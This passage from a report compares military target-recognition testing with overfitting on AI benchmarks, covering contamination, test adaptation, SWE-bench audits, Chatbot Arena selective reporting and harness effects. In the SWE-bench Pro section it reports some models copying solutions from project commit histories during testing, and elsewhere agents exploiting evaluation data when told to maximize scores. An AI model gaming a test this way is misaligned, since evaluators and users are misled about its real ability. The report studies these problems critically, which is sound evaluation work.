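of them, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 submissions this comes to 60 percent, and with 1,000 to 79 percent. The developer has learned nothing about targets, and on fresh images would be back at 50.

Contractors are unlikely to submit random guesses to the Air Force, and a military evaluation may run only a few times in several years. So few rounds reveal very little about the test data through the scores. If five versions of a recognizer each have a true accuracy of 80 percent, the best of their scores on 1,000 images will exceed 80 percent by only about one and a half points on average.

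Feedback matters more when evaluators explain the results. AFRL offers feedback to programs, and MSTAR's contractors had regular evaluations over three years. Engineers who learn that their recognizer fails on turned turrets will work on that problem, which is the purpose of testing during development. By the next round, however, turned turrets no longer show how the recognizer performs under unexpected conditions. Evaluators can keep a final set that they use once or collect new data for each round, but scores from different tests are harder to compare.

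### Predicting conditions nobody has measured

No evaluator can test every combination of vehicle, ground, weather and angle. Dudgeon warned in 1998 that running a recognizer on large data sets may reveal little about situations absent from them. He looked instead to performance models, which estimate how well any recognizer could do in a given situation. *ATR performance modeling concepts* (Ross, Baker and colleagues, 2016) explains that a recognizer uses sensor data to make decisions about the scene, whereas a performance model uses operating conditions to estimate the probabilities of those decisions.

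Dudgeon found two main approaches. The Bayesian one describes the signatures of targets and backgrounds as probability distributions and calculates how much they overlap. The other uses information theory, which comes from communications engineering. It treats the vehicle's identity as a message that reaches the analyst through a noisy channel, and estimates how much of the message the sensor and the processing lose. Either can save a program a great deal of money by showing, before anyone writes the software, that two vehicles look identical on a given radar and no software could tell them apart.

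Predicted false alarm rates depend on assumptions that may be wrong. Designers often assume that scores follow a normal distribution because the mathematics is easier. For example, a hypothetical recognizer might examine 10,000 positions in each square kilometre and report any that score more than four standard deviations above the average for open ground. Under a normal distribution, each position has a 0.0000317 chance of crossing that threshold, so the model predicts about 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre. A test over empty fields would match this prediction without revealing how buildings would change the rate. If each square kilometre also contained ten farm buildings whose scores averaged three standard deviations above those of open ground, each building would have a 16 percent chance of crossing the threshold, and the rate would rise to about 1.9, six times the prediction.

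Models also tend to treat separate pieces of evidence as independent. If a recognizer mistakes a harmless truck for a missile launcher in one image out of 100, the chance that it makes the same mistake in two independent images is one in 10,000. But a truck that resembles a missile launcher in the first image will probably resemble one in the second, so the real chance may stay close to one in 100.

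Dudgeon proposed a standard series of increasingly difficult ATR problems, with better descriptions of backgrounds and confusers, so that modellers could check their predictions one step beyond the data they had used. Progress has been slow. Ross and colleagues wrote in 2016 that developers had built many performance models, but there was rarely one that fitted a particular need. Evaluators were still working on which conditions to sample in 2024, when Zelnio, Garber and colleagues published *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance*.

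## How far the pattern matches benchmark overfitting in AI evaluation

Developers of today's AI systems also publish high scores on fixed tests, and critics often dismiss those scores as benchmark overfitting, meaning that they rose because a system or its makers adapted to the test, not because the underlying ability has grown. The target recognition record looks like an early case of this, but a score can be too high for three reasons, and their proportions have differed between the two fields. The works on AI benchmarks cited below do not appear to discuss target recognition, so the comparison is this report's own.

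### Three reasons for an undeserved score

Benchmark scores can overstate an AI model's ability in three ways. The first is what AI researchers call contamination, in which test questions or answers get into the training data, often by accident, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web. The second is adaptation, in which the questions never enter the training data, but the developer tests repeatedly and keeps whatever raises the score, so the developer's choices gradually come to fit the questions. The third is a test that is narrower than the use, as when an employer hires an accountant on the strength of an addition test.

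Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, give a way to divide up the loss when a system moves from an old test to a new one. They write it in terms of errors, but it works equally well for accuracy. Let A be the accuracy on a test and T the accuracy the system would have on an unlimited supply of similar items. Then

A(old) − A(new) = [A(old) − T(old)] + [T(old) − T(new)] + [T(new) − A(new)]

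A(old) − T(old) is the adaptivity gap, which both contamination and adaptation widen. T(old) − T(new) is the distribution gap, which comes from a change in the items themselves, so it includes the effect of a narrow test. T(new) − A(new) is due to chance and, with 10,000 new items, is unlikely to exceed about one percentage point.

Shaya's network lost 74 points when the radar scenes changed. Chance and tuning can explain only a small part of that loss, so nearly all of it comes from the distribution gap. The same gap explains most of the range cases, including Assault Breaker's parked and heated tanks, the closed target lists, the test at 15 degrees after training at 17, and the grass that revealed the vehicle. None of these scores required adapting to the test, so they are not benchmark overfitting in the strict sense.

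The record does show adaptation to test data. For example, TRW adjusted its reference data after the 1997 flight and reused the same signals. Researchers have also had the labelled MSTAR test images for decades, though nobody seems to have measured how much this raised their scores. Contamination of training data with test data is nearly absent, because developers received a recognizer's training images in known batches. The closest case is the random split of ATRNet-STAR, which puts near-duplicate views in both the training and test sets.

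### When the answers are on the web

Contamination is a much bigger problem for language models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the original fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if the repaired code passes hidden tests taken from the project's history. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

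To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced details of the bug report and the original fix, down to the line numbers. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from one of the fixes word for word. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

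OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming ability. The evidence for contamination is strong, but it doesn't fully support this conclusion. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered or how many points this added. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that appears in the software's later release notes but not in the bug report. If the model solved all 31 from memory, that added about six points to its score on the 500-task benchmark. But it may have guessed some of them correctly, and memory may also have helped it with ordinary tasks.

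### Faulty tests push scores both ways

The same audit found a problem that lowers scores. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They judged that 59.4 percent had serious faults in the tests or the description. About 36 percent had tests that were too strict. One required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Another 19 percent had tests for features that the description left out.

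The 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. Even a highly skilled programmer who worked only from the descriptions and could not guess the hidden requirements would therefore score no more than about 84 percent. Flaws in the benchmark probably account for some of the points that the best models were missing.

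OpenAI's choice of tasks to audit also resembles that of the engineers in an earlier example, who looked for an overheated sensor only in failed runs. Tests that accept bad work would mostly be among the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit, because o3 usually passed those.

OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), covered this better. It withdrew OpenAI's February recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then examined these and found 200 broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Human engineers working separately, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1 percent).

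This time the faults included tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1 percent. Such tests raise the score, while overly strict tests lower it for any model that has not memorized the expected answer.

The two kinds of fault make the 80.3 percent score hard to interpret. The agents judged 531 of the 731 tasks (72.6 percent) sound. The best model passed about 587, so at least 56 of its passes were on tasks the agents judged broken. Some of those fixes may have been correct, and others incomplete or partly remembered. OpenAI published no corrected score, so it's unclear whether the true figure is higher or lower than 80.3 percent.

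A programmer who audited the whole set estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable, according to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That figure is lower than OpenAI's, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored records of earlier changes. Those models got the answers during the test, not during training. The image headers in the Air Force's AdaptSAPS package were a similar weakness.

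### Choosing the best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organizers turn the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

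Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of those versions, so they ran their own small trial. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organizers. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The scores of the identical copies each had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If these margins are 95 percent intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average by chance alone. This illustrates what selection can do but does not show how much Meta gained. The mechanism is the same as when a developer shows a sponsor only the best of ten tests, as described earlier.

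Private tests are justified because companies have to choose which version to release, and users' votes are a sensible way to do it. If the versions really differ, picking the winner improves the product as well as the score. But this doesn't justify leaving the other scores unpublished, since readers need them to judge how much of the winner's lead is luck.

Private tests also give a company more of the questions that Arena users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in the training data from zero to 70 percent, the win rate on ArenaHard, a closely related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the benefit for other tasks was limited. A target recognizer that learns the grass at one test site gains in much the same way. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

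### Two scores on one day

In the MSTAR and coding examples, the same software was easy to compare across tests. Modern AI systems add a complication, because their scores also depend on a harness, the software that presents the task to the model, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games with no instructions, which people can solve and which AI models had found very difficult. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on games it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for several levels of reasoning effort, three of which are these:

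| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, the two harnesses' scores differed by 36 points.

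OpenAI had argued for this kind of harness two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company explained that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. OpenAI's own products use these settings, so the standard harness was less like real use in this respect.

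That objection is fair, though it is the opposite of most complaints about test ranges. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same simple interface. The organization now reports both scores with labels. Like an ROC curve, each score applies only to the combination of system and test conditions that produced it.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent, still a very large improvement. Sponsors of a radar recognizer could make the same mistake by comparing one product's result on a sharp image with another's on a blurred one.

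Comparing the two harness scores can't show whether contamination or adaptation played any part, because both used the same model. The scores do show how well it can play these games. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and closed goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world, and says it is not claiming that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

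Recht and colleagues tested the common assumption that benchmark overfitting makes gains from years of competition on one test vanish on a new one. They chose CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used image benchmarks. In ImageNet, a program must name the main object in a photograph from a list of a thousand categories. They collected new test images from the original sources, following the original instructions as closely as they could, and ran models from about a decade of research on both the original and new test sets.

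All the models did worse on the new images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, roughly equal to five years of progress. The best model on the original test fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent.

The ranking hardly changed, though. A straight line fitted the ImageNet results closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

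A model with 60 percent on the old test would get about 46 percent on the new one, and a model with 80 percent would get about 69. The gap grows from 20 points to about 22. If the newer models had gained their lead by fitting the old test images, the gap should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed most of the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images. They could not rule out a kind of adaptation that lowers every model's score on new images by about the same amount.

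The researchers' data show how sensitive the scores were to the choice of images. Paid workers had judged whether each candidate image showed the named object. When the researchers kept the ten images in each category that workers accepted most often, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. When they instead matched the workers' approval rates to those of the original images, accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original test. Both sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website.

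Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the remaining loss to the matching itself. They compare it to having a pile of trick coins that always land heads and trying to find coins that behave the same way in a pile of fair ones. If someone flips every fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads each time, the kept coins have the same record as the trick coins, but about half of their next flips will be tails. In the same way, some images passed the matching because the few workers who saw them happened to approve, so the new test was harder than its approval rates suggested. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

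The result is reassuring about adaptation, but it applies only partly to recognizers. The ImageNet team tried to reproduce the old conditions, whereas an army uses its recognizer on different ground. In ATRNet-STAR, the ranking did not hold when the conditions changed. A buyer also needs the actual detection and false alarm rates, not just the ranking. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, similarly argues that rankings transfer well from one dataset to another but absolute scores do not.

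Researchers designed the ImageNot dataset to differ from ImageNet as much as possible, yet the main network designs ranked in the same order on both. But the researchers first retrained every network on ImageNot, whereas a target recognizer sent to a new country has usually not been retrained on data from there.

### What later studies found

Later work has mostly confirmed that ordinary adaptation to a benchmark does less harm than theory allows. Researchers who compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little evidence of severe overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites this as a reason to use competitions to test generative AI.

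In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of choosing a model's settings by its test score, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, trying 30 combinations of settings (such as the learning rate) at a time, and compared choosing among the 30 by score on the test set with choosing by score on separate data. Choosing on the test set did raise the score. But on the two image benchmarks, both methods led to the same score in 41 and 48 percent of the runs, nearly always because they picked the same settings. In 20 of the 24 results in their main comparison, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed if every model was tuned on the test set in the same way.

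This suggests that tuning on the public MSTAR images probably added little to published scores, compared with the tens of points lost when backgrounds and angles changed. The evidence is limited, since none of the five benchmarks was a radar benchmark and the search covered only 30 combinations. Fregonara and colleagues also warn that a model tuned on the test has an unfair advantage over one that is not.

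Adaptation can still be severe if someone sets out to exploit the test. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks. Agents that saw only scores, or only whether each model beat the best so far, found approaches that also worked on fresh data. A summary of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) was usually enough for another agent to reproduce the performance, so the approach could hold very little information about particular test items. When the researchers gave the agents the evaluation data itself and told them to maximize the score by any means, the score was more than 10 percent better than on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

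The ImageNet evidence may also carry over poorly to language models. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) reports that language model benchmarks give conflicting rankings even when they are meant to measure similar skills. If two tests of the same skill rank two models differently, at least one ranking depends on something other than that skill.

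### Comparing the remedies

Evaluators in both fields have turned to similar remedies. The table matches them according to what they do.

| AI evaluation | Target recognition | What it mainly addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private test sets | Sequestered images | Contamination and much of adaptation |
| Newly written problems | New images of new vehicles on new ground | Contamination, adaptation and, if the conditions change, narrowness |
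| Outside evaluators | Government evaluation teams | Selective reporting |
| Questions from ordinary users | Operational tests with typical military users | Narrowness |

A private AI test is usually less private than a sequestered set of radar images. Many leading AI models run only on their developers' computers, so the evaluator has to send the questions there instead of installing the software as military evaluators do. Singh and colleagues note that a company that hosts its own model receives all the questions Arena users ask it. Evaluators can ask the developer to promise not to keep the questions, but sequestration doesn't depend on such a promise.

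A hidden AI test also wears out with use, as *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains. One defence is to give less feedback. Under the scheme that Bertran and colleagues used, the developer learns only whether a model has set a new record. If the test has n items and N different histories of feedback are possible, the record holder's measured accuracy is within

√(ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

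of its true accuracy, except with probability δ. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven records, the margin is 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh, although about 14 million histories can lead to the seventh. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of N. It grows faster when a benchmark ranks models in many categories at once, since more submissions can then become the best in something. Reporting a recognizer's score for each operating condition has the same drawback.

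Writing new AI problems is generally easier than flying a radar over forty vehicles for months. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new coding problems specifically for testing, and recommends privately written ones. It cites the example of GDPval, a benchmark for which professionals wrote the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. This takes many people, and the ImageNet rebuild shows that a new test can accidentally be several points harder or easier than the old one. Evaluators therefore have to run the old models on the new problems too before they can measure progress. New problems written the same way as the old ones are also just as narrow, as new images of the same tank in the same field would be.

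Outside evaluation is the most direct answer to selective reporting. ARC Prize ran Astra under both harnesses and published both results, so OpenAI could quote the higher figure, 99.9 percent, in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, but could not hide the lower one. In the coding audits, by contrast, OpenAI examined benchmarks that ranked its own models. To its credit, it published findings that undermined its own high scores, but an outsider would have had less reason to start with the tasks that OpenAI's models failed. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish the score of every version a company submits, much like requiring contractors to list every run, and limit private versions to a small number, such as three at a time.

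AI evaluation has no close equivalent of the operational test that US law requires for major weapons. Chatbot Arena comes nearest, because ordinary users choose the questions, but they do so on a website and vote for the answer they prefer, and nobody checks what happened when they used that answer. Testers of a tank recognizer can also list the vehicles, seasons and viewing angles that matter, even if they can't test them all. Evaluators of a general-purpose AI system have no such list, so they can't easily estimate how much of its use a benchmark covers.
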